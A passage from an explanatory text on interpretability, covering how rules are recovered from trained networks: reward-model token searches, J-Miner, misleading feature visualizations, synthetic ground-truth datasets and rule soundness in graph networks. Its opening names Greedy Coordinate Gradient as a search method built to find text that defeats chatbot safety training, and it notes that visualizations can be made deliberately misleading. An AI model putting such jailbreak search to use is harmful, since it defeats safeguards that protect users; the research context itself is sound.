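Trying every pair of tokens would take about 65 billion runs for the larger vocabulary, so Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient for longer responses. Other researchers had developed this method to find text that defeats a chatbot's safety training. It starts from a string such as "x x x" and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient to estimate which swaps would help. The number of tokens stays the same.

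In one model, this search found the word "LOVE" with asterisks around it, the usual markup for bold type. It scored 9.05, compared with 4.56 for "LOVE" alone, the best single token. This suggests that the model scores bold type higher, which one could test by adding asterisks to other words.

Even a complete search of one-token responses is limited, because real responses are usually much longer. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not show how the models behave when developers use them to train a chatbot.

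### A weighted rule from real texts

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recovers rules from language models fine-tuned to classify text. It starts from real texts rather than generated examples, but it is relevant here because it produces a short rule for a whole class and tests the rule by editing inputs.

At many points inside the classifier, J-Miner translates the internal activity at each position of a text into scores for words in the vocabulary. It keeps the three highest-scoring words at each point. A word counts as active if it appears anywhere in the resulting collection, whether or not the text contains it. J-Miner then selects the 16 words whose activity differs most between the two predicted classes, and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's answers:

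$$z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{16} w_j c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is active and 0 if not, and the rule assigns the text to the positive class when $z$ is above zero. For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the active words included "amazing", "bad" and "worse". The negative weights of "bad" and "worse" outweighed the positive weight of "amazing", and both the rule and the classifier labeled the tweet negative.

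On six tasks, the rules averaged 88.8% fidelity on new texts. Rules of the same size that used only the words in the text averaged 71.7%. The table also shows results of the editing test described below it.

| Task | Fidelity of J-Miner's rule | Fidelity of printed-word rule | Correct direction, chosen words deleted | Correct direction, random words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.3% | 92.3% | 74% | 59% |
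| Sentiment | 84.3% | 62.3% | 56% | 47% |
| Formality | 95.3% | 78.7% | 57% | 46% |
| Film reviews | 89.5% | 69.8% | 51% | 39% |
| Toxic comments | 90.5% | 61.0% | 59% | 38% |
| Sarcasm | 75.0% | 66.3% | 68% | 62% |

For the editing test, Gao and colleagues took the active word that contributed most to the rule's score, deleted the parts of the text where it was active, and predicted whether the classifier's score would rise or fall. As a control, they deleted the same number of words at random. Averaged over the tasks, the prediction was right about 61% of the time for the targeted deletions and 48% for the random ones.

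The difference of 12.45 percentage points is clear evidence that the rules identify words that matter to the classifier. But in about four edits out of ten, the score moved in the opposite direction from the prediction or did not change. The test also left out over a third of the texts, for example because no word was active or the edit would have removed at least half the text. The rules are much better at reproducing the classifier's answers than at predicting how an edit will change them.

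The classifier was wrong on 281 of the test texts. J-Miner's rules made the same mistake on 66% of them, compared with 51% for the printed-word rules. As with Craven and Shavlik's decision trees, overall fidelity is high, but agreement is weaker on the classifier's mistakes, which best show whether the rules describe the classifier or only the task.

The rules are also harder to read than they look. On average, a word appeared in the text only about 10% of the times it was active, so a person can't apply a rule just by looking for its words. A simpler translation of the internal activity gave slightly higher fidelity on four tasks (90.8% against 89.9%), although most of the words it selected were fragments or in non-English scripts. So high fidelity doesn't show that the English names describe what the internal activity represents.

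Gao and colleagues also trained a separate small model to predict from the text which of the 16 words would be active, and applied the unchanged rule to its predictions. Fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, even though the small model got all 16 right on only 18% of texts. Its mistakes tended to move the score towards the classifier's answer, so the rule can match the classifier even when the predicted words are wrong.

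### Why editing text is less exact

An investigator can insert UGCAUG into an RNA sequence without changing any other letter, and can do the same in 1,000 background sequences, at any position or spacing. The backgrounds can be random because a random sequence of letters is still a possible piece of RNA. The insertion may occasionally create or destroy another pattern, but averaging over many backgrounds reduces the effect of these changes.

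Text has no equally neutral background. Classifiers do not normally receive random strings of words, so the investigator has to edit real sentences, where words depend on each other. Deleting "not" from "the film was not bad" reverses the judgement, and deleting "bad" leaves a sentence that seems unfinished. Either edit also changes the sentence's length and grammar.

In one toxic comment, J-Miner's rule relied most on the word "hate", which was active at "dark" and "shameless" although that word did not appear in the comment. Deleting "dark" and "shameless" changed the classifier's answer to "not toxic", while deleting "won" and "best" did not. But deleting the first pair also switched off three other active words in the rule, so the test shows that "dark" and "shameless" mattered to the classifier, but not that they mattered because of "hate".

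## How can a generated example suggest a rule the model does not use?

A generated example can mislead an investigator even when the network gives it a very high score. The search may have found an input that the network responds to but never receives in use. The prior may have added a pattern that doesn't affect the score. Or the example may be sound, but the investigator may infer more from it than it supports. These errors need different checks, and a check that catches one can miss another or even seem to confirm the mistaken conclusion.

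### A feature that training never used

Suppose a model has three input features and the score $S(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + 10x_3 + b$. In every training example, the third feature was zero. It might be a blood test that the hospital had not yet introduced, with zeros filling the empty column. Training changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so the third weight never changed, and 10 is simply the value it had at the start. (Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would gradually wear down an unused weight.)

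As in the model with two features, the highest-scoring input of length at most 1 is the weight vector divided by its length, which is $\sqrt{125}$ or about 11.2:

$$x^* = \frac{(3, 4, 10)}{11.2} \approx (0.27,\ 0.36,\ 0.89)$$

The third feature dominates this input, so an investigator would probably report that the model mainly responds to a high value of it. But on every real input, the third feature adds 10 × 0 = 0 to the score, so the answer depends only on the other two. A search restricted to inputs with $x_3 = 0$ would have returned (0.6, 0.8, 0).

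The model really is sensitive to the third feature. Raising that feature from 0 to 1 adds 10 to the score, while raising both of the others from 0 to 1 adds only 7. If the hospital introduces the blood test, the model's predictions may change drastically, and nobody could have foreseen this from the existing patient records alone. But the third feature plays no part in the learned rule for the existing patients. It is never high for them, so the rule "predict yes if the third feature is high" would give "no" for every patient.

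Deleting features from the generated example would not expose the error, because the test starts from an input that the model never receives. Setting the third feature to zero lowers the score from $11.2 + b$ to $2.2 + b$. The test measures this drop accurately, and the drop seems to confirm that the third feature matters most.

In images, training usually leaves open the weight on a combination of pixels rather than on a single one. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same brightness in every training photograph. Only the sum of their weights then affects the training scores, so the weights (1, 1) and (3, −1) fit the data equally well. The first pair gives the maximiser (0.71, 0.71), a smooth bright patch. The second gives (0.95, −0.32), a bright pixel next to a dark one (with brightness centred on zero). Each pixel is within its normal range, so checking them one at a time would not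 reveal the unusual combination. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar rather than identical, but this effect probably helps explain why a search without a prior produces noise.

### Unrecognisable images with high confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave an early demonstration in real networks in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps a changed image if the network gives it a higher probability for some class than it gave any earlier image. One version changed each pixel separately. Another produced each image from a small network that computes a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to create symmetrical and repeated patterns.

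The first target was a classifier of handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%. Within 200 generations, the classifier labeled the typical evolved image with 99.99% confidence, although none of the images looked like a digit. The second target was AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs with 1,000 classes. Changing pixels separately worked less well on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was only 21.59%, but images that looked like noise reached at least 99% in 45 classes. With the patterned images, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

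Someone who already knows the class can often see why the network assigned it to one of these images. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and images for the digit 1 tend to have vertical bars. The investigator could reasonably propose that red stitching raises the score for "baseball", but should not conclude that an image must contain a ball to score highly.

Some images evolved on one network also received at least 99.99% confidence from a second network, in some cases one with the same design but different random starting weights. The high scores of those images are therefore less likely to come from leftover starting weights, like the 10 in the invented model. Other images scored highly only on the network used to evolve them.

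Nguyen and colleagues also tried to repair the digit classifier by adding the evolved images to the training data as an extra class. The retrained network recognised those images, but a new search found others that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. High confidence therefore did not show that an input resembled the original training data, even after the network had been trained on some of the evolved images.

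### Comparing generated images with photographs layer by layer

Modern generated images look much more natural than these, but they may still affect the network differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to check. If a generated image of a cat shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same internal units as photographs of cats.

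The researchers tested InceptionV1, a photograph classifier, using a widely used image-generation method by Olah and colleagues. They generated ten images for each of ten randomly chosen classes. Because the targets were class scores, the researchers knew what each image was supposed to show, which they would not have known for an internal unit.

For each image, they recorded the activity of all the units in each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers. They then compared pairs of images, one layer at a time, by Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both images put the units in the same order of activity and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. There were three kinds of pair:

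- two photographs of the same class, the most similarity one could hope for ($s_{\text{same}}$)
- two photographs of different classes, the similarity to expect from unrelated images ($s_{\text{diff}}$)
- a photograph and a generated image of the same class ($s_{\text{gen}}$)

They excluded photographs that the network misclassified. Even with ordinary classes, two photographs share some activity, so they rescaled the results to make the two baselines 0 and 1:

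$$\text{normalised similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{gen}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

For example, if the correlations in a layer are 0.50 for the same class, 0.40 for different classes and 0.42 for generated images, the normalised similarity is 0.2.

The normalised similarity was close to zero through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, a generated cat produced activity about as similar to a cat photograph's as a photograph of a flower or a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same overall result.

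Differences in the earliest layers would not matter much, because those layers respond to simple features such as edges, and a drawing of a cat can have quite different edges from a photograph of one. But the similarity was also low in the middle layers, which other researchers had described as responding to more complex patterns and parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these generated images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

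That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The check shows that the network computes its high score for the generated image differently from the way it scores photographs, so we cannot assume that the features we see in the image are the ones that matter in photographs. But it does not show that any particular rule inferred from the image is false. The network might process a generated cat and a real one differently in most layers and still score both highly because of their ears and whiskers.

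The generated images may have failed only because they are unusual. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with two other sets of photographs. One had the same classes as the training data but was harder for classifiers like this one, and the other had only classes the network had never learned. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either set were still much more alike than a generated image and an ordinary photograph. However, both photographs in each pair came from the same unusual set, while a generated image and a photograph come from different sets. Comparing photographs of cats with paintings of cats would have been a closer control.

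Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who controls a network can make its generated images misleading while barely changing its answers on ordinary photographs.

### A method designed to pass the check

Tagade and Rumbelow developed Prototype Generation in response to a 2023 version of this criticism. Their test uses the same rank correlation, but with the average activity for a class instead of single photographs. The full results include a second network and a baseline of photographs from other classes:

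| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On the normalised scale, these averages are about 1.4 for ResNet-18's generated images and 1.6 for InceptionV1's. Both exceed the supposed maximum of 1, which is possible because the comparison is with an average. In 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 150 of InceptionV1's 223, the generated images were also closer to the average than individual photographs were in the size of the activity, not only in its order.

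Tuning the random transformations for this measure gave their method less of an advantage than it might seem, because they tuned only on the goldfish class in ResNet-18, and the same settings also worked for the 11 other classes and for InceptionV1.

Their figures also support the original criticism of the older method. In ResNet-18, the three images they show from that method matched the class average less well than photographs of other classes did. The failure that Geirhos and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on the generation method and to be avoidable. *VITAL* builds a similar requirement into the search by matching internal features to those of real images.

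Even if a generated image produces a natural pattern of activity, a reader still can't tell from that pattern which parts of the image raise the score. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore used two generated images to make predictions about real photographs. One of them, ResNet-18's image for "academic gown", showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns more reliably on lighter-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet, and the network's accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people.

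The difference is in the predicted direction, but with groups of that size, a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if skin colour made no difference. (The figure of 72.5% is also impossible with exactly 50 photographs, so the actual number must have differed.)

The image generated for "mortarboard", the flat cap worn at graduations, showed a face much less clearly than the image for "academic gown". Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that adding a face would make the network mistake caps for gowns. In photographs that contained no gowns, the network's accuracy was 92.3% on caps without a face and 70.5% on caps with one, and the average probability it gave to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

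This is better evidence for a rule than any correlation between layers, because it tests the rule on real inputs. But the photographs with faces presumably also differed in other ways, such as showing shoulders and a smaller cap, so the face may not be the cause. Two successful predictions also can't show how often such predictions fail, or whether images from the older method would have suggested the same predictions.

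### Patterns that come from the prior

Geirhos and colleagues point out that an image can pass their check and still mislead readers. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and the network's "cow" score depends only on the grass. A realistic generated image of a cow on grass would activate the usual units in every layer, but a reader would naturally, and wrongly, conclude that the network recognises cows.

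A prior can produce such an image. Suppose the weights are now (3, 4, 0), so the third feature has no effect on the score, but in real data it always equals the first. A strict prior would allow only inputs with $x_3 = x_1$. The highest-scoring input of length at most 1 is then about (0.33, 0.88, 0.33). The third feature appears as strongly as the first, even though the model does not use it.

In this case, deleting features shows which ones affect the score. Removing the third feature leaves the score unchanged, and removing the first lowers it by 1. The unused blood test had the opposite problem. Deleting it seemed to confirm that it was important, but checking real patient records would have shown that it was always zero. An investigator therefore needs to both edit the generated example and check it against real inputs.

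Nguyen and colleagues edited their evolved images by hand to find out where a pattern came from. Many of the images repeated one element, such as the buttons of a remote control. The small network that drew the images tends to produce repetition, so the pattern might have had nothing to do with the classifier. When they removed some of the copies, the classifier's confidence fell for many images, usually by a small amount. The repetition was therefore not only a product of the drawing network.

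The size of the effect is harder to judge because they measured confidence rather than the class score. With two classes, a seemingly negligible fall in confidence from 99.99% to 99.9% means the gap between the two scores has shrunk from 9.2 to 6.9. They took the result as a sign that classifiers learn parts of objects rather than their overall arrangement. That may be right, but a higher score for an image with far too many buttons does not show how the classifier treats real remote controls with a normal number of buttons.

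Sometimes an investigator can run the search again without the prior. When Wang and Shen did this, the NO₂ groups disappeared from their generated molecules. If a pattern disappears, the prior may have supplied it. If the pattern remains, it raises the score, though perhaps only on unrealistic inputs.

### Different models with the same maximum

A reader who has only the maximum must guess how the network treats other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this guess can fail badly, and their argument includes a very simple case. Take two features between 0 and 1 and two possible models:

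$$f(x) = x_1 \qquad\qquad g(x) = 1 - x_2$$

Both models give their highest score, 1, to the input (1, 0) and their lowest score, 0, to (0, 1). An investigator who has seen only these two inputs cannot tell whether a model's rule is "the first feature is high" or "the second feature is low". The models differ on the input (1, 1), where $f$ gives 1 and $g$ gives 0.

For any method of predicting a neural network's scores from its highest- and lowest-scoring inputs, there is some network on which the method does no better than always guessing the midpoint between its highest and lowest scores. Showing several maxima instead of one does not remove the problem, because two different networks can share all of them.

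This result covers the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces networks for which a sensible guess about the rule is wrong. The proof is a good reason to distrust a rule that someone has only read from a picture, but an investigator can still test such a rule by changing the input. For example, changing the second feature of (1, 0) to 1 distinguishes $f$ from $g$.

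### How well people predict a unit's response

Experiments with people give some idea of how often the guess succeeds. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants reference images that strongly or weakly activate a unit inside InceptionV1. These images were either generated or natural. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit strongly.

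Participants were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with natural images, and they were faster and more confident with the natural ones. Without any reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment, accuracy under the same arrangement was 72% with generated images and 91% with natural ones. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it.

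Generated images clearly helped participants, but the photographs that most activated the unit helped more. One objection is that natural reference images have an unfair advantage when the test images are also natural, because participants can match their general appearance without understanding what activates the unit. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how networks treat natural images. That is a fair answer if the goal is prediction, but it doesn't settle whether generated images are better at showing which part of a photograph activates the unit. The task was also easy by design, because one test photograph was among those that activated the unit most and the other among those that activated it least.

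Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hidden. They placed one patch where it reduces the unit's activity most and the other where it reduces activity least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activates the unit more. A generated image should be especially useful for this task if it isolates what the unit responds to, such as a dog's eye rather than its whole face.

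| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two hidden patches |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 82% | 68% |
| Natural | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | near 50% | 60% |

Generated images helped participants about as much as natural ones on this task, as did a mixture of the two and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Each raised accuracy by only 6 to 8 percentage points over having no reference images. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, which requires no knowledge of the unit, was right 63% of the time. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the participants, which suggests that the participants were not just careless.

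The second result is more worrying for rule recovery, because a recovered rule should let us predict the effect of a change. However, both studies used one network and one method of generating images, and they tested internal units rather than classes. A class name helps a reader interpret the image, but it also gives the reader expectations that may be wrong. The hidden patch's fixed size and shape may also have made some of the choices harder than necessary.

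Geirhos and colleagues suggest that natural images may have done better in the first study because generated images activate the network so differently. They also found a possible reason why some units are easier to understand than others. The gradient never turns in a linear model, so they measured how sharply it turned in the first steps of the search for 84 units in InceptionV1. The less it turned, the better people predicted the unit's response in a later experiment. They call this evidence preliminary because the correlation was modest (−0.36) and another measure of how straight the search was showed no relationship.

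### One unit, several apparent concepts

A clear pattern in real inputs can also mislead a reader. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activity of a unit and looked at the ten sentences in a dataset that activated the unit most.

For unit 221, the top sentences from a dataset of online questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Any one of these lists would have suggested a simple rule, but that rule would have failed on the other datasets. On average, the researchers found 2.5 patterns per unit across four datasets.

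Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed these lists with lists of ten random sentences to see how easily people find patterns. Two people judged each list without knowing which kind it was.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both readers saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random combination of units | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

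At least one reader saw a pattern in about half of the lists of random sentences. Readers differed greatly. One found a pattern in 56% of the lists they judged, and another reported an average of 1.6 patterns per list. Adding a second reader who doesn't know the first one's answer is an easy safeguard, since the two readers rarely both saw a pattern in the same random list.

But two readers would not have prevented the mistake about unit 221, because the patterns in its top sentences were real. Random combinations of units produced patterns just as often as single units did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that a unit has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that the model gives similar numbers to sentences with similar content, so the ten sentences that score highest in any direction often lie close together and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so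 the top sentences differ from one dataset to the next.

The researchers also divided each dataset into five groups by a unit's activity and counted common words in each group. Some patterns held in all four datasets: for 1.9% of word-unit pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups in every one. That share is small, but chance alone would produce a steady trend in a single dataset only 1.7% of the time, and in all four much less often. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

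This study used real sentences, so it doesn't directly show that generated examples have the same problem. But a learned image generator or diffusion model reflects the images it was trained on, much as a list of top sentences reflects the dataset it was drawn from. Repeating the search with a generator or diffusion model trained on different images would show whether a pattern depends on those training images.

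## What does a match with a synthetic dataset's known rule prove?

Real photographs and molecules rarely come with a complete labelling rule, so researchers usually have no known rule to compare with one recovered from a network trained on them. They therefore often test a recovery method on a synthetic dataset, in which a program produces both the inputs and the labels. They train a network on the data, recover a rule from the network and compare it with the labelling rule they wrote.

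### Building the dataset

The designer chooses a labelling rule. A program then generates inputs, labels them by the rule, and varies everything else independently of the label. For the rule "contains a red square", the program chooses sizes, positions and backgrounds in the same way for "yes" and "no" drawings. Otherwise one of these could become a shortcut, as size did in the invented case.

Even without shortcuts, a network can reach high accuracy without learning every condition. Suppose a rule requires ten features to be present, so only one of the 1,024 possible combinations satisfies it. To balance the classes, the designer gives half the inputs all ten features and draws the rest at random from the other 1,023 combinations. A network that ignores one of the ten conditions makes a mistake only when that feature is missing and the other nine are present. On average, this happens in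 one of every 1,023 "no" inputs, so the network's accuracy is about 99.95%.

A better design includes many near misses. If every "no" input lacked exactly one of the ten features, with each equally likely to be missing, the same network would misclassify a tenth of the "no" inputs and its accuracy would fall to 95%. Both datasets use the same labelling rule, but only training on the second puts much pressure on the network to learn all of it.

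### What a match or a mismatch shows

A mismatch with the known rule may come from an error in either the network or the method. Wang and Shen's network was wrong because it accepted false House-X motifs. In another case, the XGNN method failed to produce any cycles for a classifier that recognised them perfectly.

Sometimes two rules differ only in wording. For example, the cycle rule and the edge-count rule always give the same answer on connected graphs. Comparing rules by their answers is therefore safer than comparing them by their wording.

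A match is harder to interpret because the investigator may have known the rule beforehand. Suppose 80 of 100 networks have learned the labelling rule, and a method produces examples that clearly show it for 48 of them. An investigator who doesn't know the rule reports it for roughly those 48, while one who does might also see it in half of the other 52 sets of examples. The second investigator would then report 74 matches, but 26 of them are no evidence that the method works, including 10 for networks that never learned the rule.

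The prior can also produce a match, as GIN-Graph's prior may have done by imitating the motifs in real graphs. Running the whole procedure on an untrained network, or on one trained with shuffled labels, can test for this. If the labelling rule still appears, it can't have come from what the network learned.

### When the answer key is the wrong standard

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber and colleagues (2021) criticised the use of known rules to judge explanations of graph networks. Most of the methods they considered explain a single prediction by marking the nodes or edges that mattered. Researchers often score such an explanation by its Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes in both the explanation and the ground truth, divided by the number in either. Four of the problems they identified also affect rules for a whole class, and simple invented examples show how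 each arises.

The evidence for a label may be redundant, so a network may need only part of it. A house motif has five nodes. Four form a square, and the fifth connects to two of them to form a triangular roof. If the rest of the graph contains no triangles, a network can recognise a house by its roof alone. If the network does so, an explanation that marks only the three roof nodes describes it correctly, but the explanation's Jaccard index with the full house is 3/5, or 0.6. For the same reason, the recovered rule "contains a triangle" would fail a comparison with the labelling rule "contains a house".

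An explanation may also score well for trivial reasons. Suppose the graph consists of the house and one extra node, and someone marks five of the six nodes at random. They have a 1/6 chance of marking exactly the house, which gives an index of 1. Otherwise they mark four of its nodes and the extra one, which gives an index of 4/6. The average is 0.72, so random guessing scores higher on average than the correct explanation of the network that uses only the roof.

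A weak model may not have learned the dataset's rule, in which case the correct recovered rule won't match the answer key. Suppose the dataset's rule is "red square". Half the drawings contain one red square, and the other half are divided equally between red circles, blue squares and blue circles. A network that detects only red classifies 83% of them correctly, and the correct recovered rule for this network is "red". A network may also memorise its training labels, as a transformer built for one public puzzle did.

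Finally, the network may assign one class by default. Suppose its score for "no" is always 0, and its score for "yes" is 2 if there is a red square and −2 if there isn't. It classifies every drawing correctly, but the gradient of the "no" score is zero everywhere, so a search for a typical "no" drawing returns whatever it started from. Any pattern in the result is an artefact, so comparing it with the labelling rule is meaningless.

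### A generator designed to avoid these problems

In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) present ShapeGGen, a program that generates graphs with known correct explanations. They designed it to avoid redundant evidence, trivial explanations and weak models.

ShapeGGen starts with many copies of a motif, such as the house, and attaches a random number of further nodes to each. It then links these pieces so that every node is near between one and $K$ motifs, where a node is near a motif if it has an edge to at least one of the motif's nodes. The network must predict how many motifs each node is near. The standard dataset has 1,200 houses, over 10,000 nodes and $K = 2$, so the network has to distinguish nodes near one house from nodes near two.

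Counting houses makes some of the problems less likely. Detecting one house isn't enough to predict "two", and no class is made up of nodes without houses. The houses are also scattered through a large graph, which should make them harder to mark by chance. Agarwal and colleagues recommend few links between the pieces when there are many pieces, because networks perform poorly if all the nodes are close together.

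But the design can't guarantee that the network uses the evidence in the answer key. A network could check for a second house and answer "one" by default when it finds none. It could still recognise a house by its roof if triangles are rare elsewhere. Each node also has 11 numerical features, four of which the program generates from the node's label. The answer key lists both those four features and the houses as important, but a network might rely mostly on one or the other.

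For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues also measure faithfulness, which compares an explanation with the network instead of with the answer key. They keep only the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and calculate how much the network's probabilities change. For explanations in terms of node features, the best method they tested scored only 0.001 better than a random choice. This may be because the methods were poor at finding the important features, or because the network classified mainly by the houses, in which case it would hardly matter which features remained.

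### High accuracy without the labelling rule

The strongest evidence that a network can be highly accurate without learning the labelling rule comes from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. For example, a link from Paris to France might mean "is the capital of". These graphs are incomplete, so developers train networks to predict the missing facts.

In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024), Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues applied known logical rules to two existing knowledge graphs and added every fact that followed. One type of rule was symmetry, in which a relation from x to y implies the same relation from y to x. Another was hierarchy, in which one relation between x and y implies a second relation between them. They then hid 10% of the facts and trained networks to predict these from the rest.

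Because they knew the rules behind the added facts, they could ask whether each rule was sound for the network. Let $T_r(D)$ be the facts that follow from a set of facts $D$ by the rule $r$, and let $T_N(D)$ be the facts that the network $N$ predicts. The rule is sound if:

$$T_r(D) \subseteq T_N(D) \quad \text{for every } D$$

Whenever the rule's conditions hold, the network predicts the rule's conclusion, whatever other facts are present. The network may also predict other things.

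The structure of these networks makes a proof possible without trying every possible set of facts, which nobody could do. The networks add up signals from neighbouring nodes, multiplied by weights that can be negative, so some additional facts lower a prediction's score. Suppose the score starts at 5, each additional fact of a certain kind lowers it by 0.1, and the network predicts the conclusion when the score is at least 0. After 51 such facts, the network stops predicting the conclusion, although the rule's conditions still hold. If the score for a relation can fall without limit in this way, no rule that concludes that relation is sound.

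Morris and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks whose negative weights they set to zero throughout training. In the second kind, adding facts can never lower a score, so a rule only needs to be tested on small sets of facts that just satisfy its conditions. The researchers trained ten networks of each kind per dataset. The table gives the average accuracy and the share of the known rules that were sound.

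| Dataset | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: sound | No negative weights: accuracy | No negative weights: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 98.9% | 0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| WN-sym | 99.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| WN-superhier | 99.7% | 0% | 99.7% | 98% |
| FB-hier | 92.2% | 0% | 97.5% | 54% |
| FB-sym | 94.0% | 0% | 98.1% | 91% |
| FB-superhier | 98.9% | 0% | 99.7% | 52% |

(WN and FB are the two original knowledge graphs. The "superhier" datasets contain many more consequences of the hierarchy rules, to make the rules as easy as possible to learn.)

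The ordinary networks had no sound rules, neither the known ones nor any others of the same logical form. On WN-superhier, they were almost as accurate as the other kind of network, which satisfied nearly all the known rules without exception, so accuracy alone could not have distinguished the two.

However, soundness is a very strict standard. The proof adds as many facts as it needs, perhaps far more than any real knowledge graph contains about one thing. An ordinary network may well follow the symmetry rule on nearly all realistic inputs, and the rule would then have high fidelity on those inputs. A useful further test would add facts gradually and record how many it takes to change the prediction. The failure matters in practice if five facts are enough, but probably not if it takes five thousand.

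The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. Morris and colleagues usually created false facts for the test by replacing the relation in a true fact with another at random, so few would be near misses. Another dataset did include near misses. Some of its rules apply only if a certain other fact is absent, and the false facts broke exactly that condition. The ordinary networks reached 89.0% accuracy on it, about ten points lower than on WN-hier, though part of the drop may be because rules about absence are harder to learn. The networks without negative weights fell to 66.9% because they can't represent rules that require a fact to be absent.

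Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, repeated the test with networks that average the signals from neighbours instead of adding them. They again ruled out negative weights, and trained five networks on WN-sym. The networks reached 100% accuracy, but a search through all 360,448 candidate rules found just two sound ones across the five networks. Neither was a symmetry rule, since both had four conditions.

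They attribute this to the design of the network. When a network averages over neighbours, a neighbour that supports a prediction counts for less as more neighbours are added. As a result, few conditions on neighbours can guarantee the prediction. Morris and Horrocks prove that, for the rules they consider, the conditions of a sound rule must in effect concern the same ordered pair as its conclusion. A symmetry rule has a condition on the pair (x, y) but a conclusion about (y, x), so it could not have been sound however the network was trained.

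On WN-sym, two kinds of network without negative weights both reached 100% accuracy, but all the symmetry rules were sound for one and none were sound for the other, the averaging network. An investigator who recovered "the relation is symmetric" from the averaging network would match the labelling rule and correctly describe the network's answers on the test data. However, the network doesn't follow that rule in general, because enough irrelevant neighbours can overturn its prediction.

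A proven rule can also look like a mistake. On a dataset about a university, Morris and Horrocks found networks for which the rule "everything is a publication" was sound. The networks learned this absurd rule because publications in that dataset have no incoming links. Anyone who judged the rule-extraction method by whether its output matched the labelling rule would count this as a failure, although the extracted rule is provably true of the network and exposes a fault in it.

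### When "rule accuracy" measures something else

A published rule-accuracy figure may not describe the classifier at all. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents FLUENT, a program that explains an image by choosing from a list of expert-written rules. Besides the classifier, FLUENT uses separate predictors for visual concepts, such as "fuzzy body" in photographs of bees. These predictors are trained on labelled examples of each concept.

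FLUENT gives each rule $r$ a score that combines the two sources of evidence:

$$w(r) = P(\hat\ell \mid \ell_r) \times \sum_{c \text{ satisfies } r} \; \prod_i P(\hat c_i \mid c_i)\, P(c_i)$$

The first factor is the probability that the classifier outputs its actual answer $\hat\ell$ when the true class is the rule's class, $\ell_r$. The sum covers every combination $c$ of the rule's concepts, each present or absent, that satisfies the rule. It weights each combination by how common its concepts are and how well they fit the predictors' outputs $\hat c_i$. FLUENT selects the rule with the highest score.

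The synthetic test has three classes, 16 concepts and six rules, two for each class. Each concept is an abstract pattern placed somewhere in the image. A typical rule requires one of two patterns, one of two others, and the absence of four more. Rule accuracy is the share of 300 test images for which FLUENT selects the rule the image satisfies. The selected rule also implies a class, which Mirhaji and colleagues check separately.

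| Network | Classifier's accuracy | Rule accuracy | Accuracy of the class implied by the rule | Rule and classifier agree on the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 69.7% | 85.3% | 33.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, without supervised fine-tuning | 94.7% | 54.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |

ResNet-50's classifier did little better than guessing among three classes. Because its answers are weak evidence about the true class, the first factor in the score differs little between rules, and the concept predictors largely determine which rule is selected. The selected rules imply the correct class for 85.3% of the images but match the classifier's answer for only a third. A rule that usually gives a different answer from the classifier can't be the reason for the classifier's answer. Mirhaji and colleagues state that FLUENT does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. Rule accuracy measures how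 well the program identifies what is in the image.

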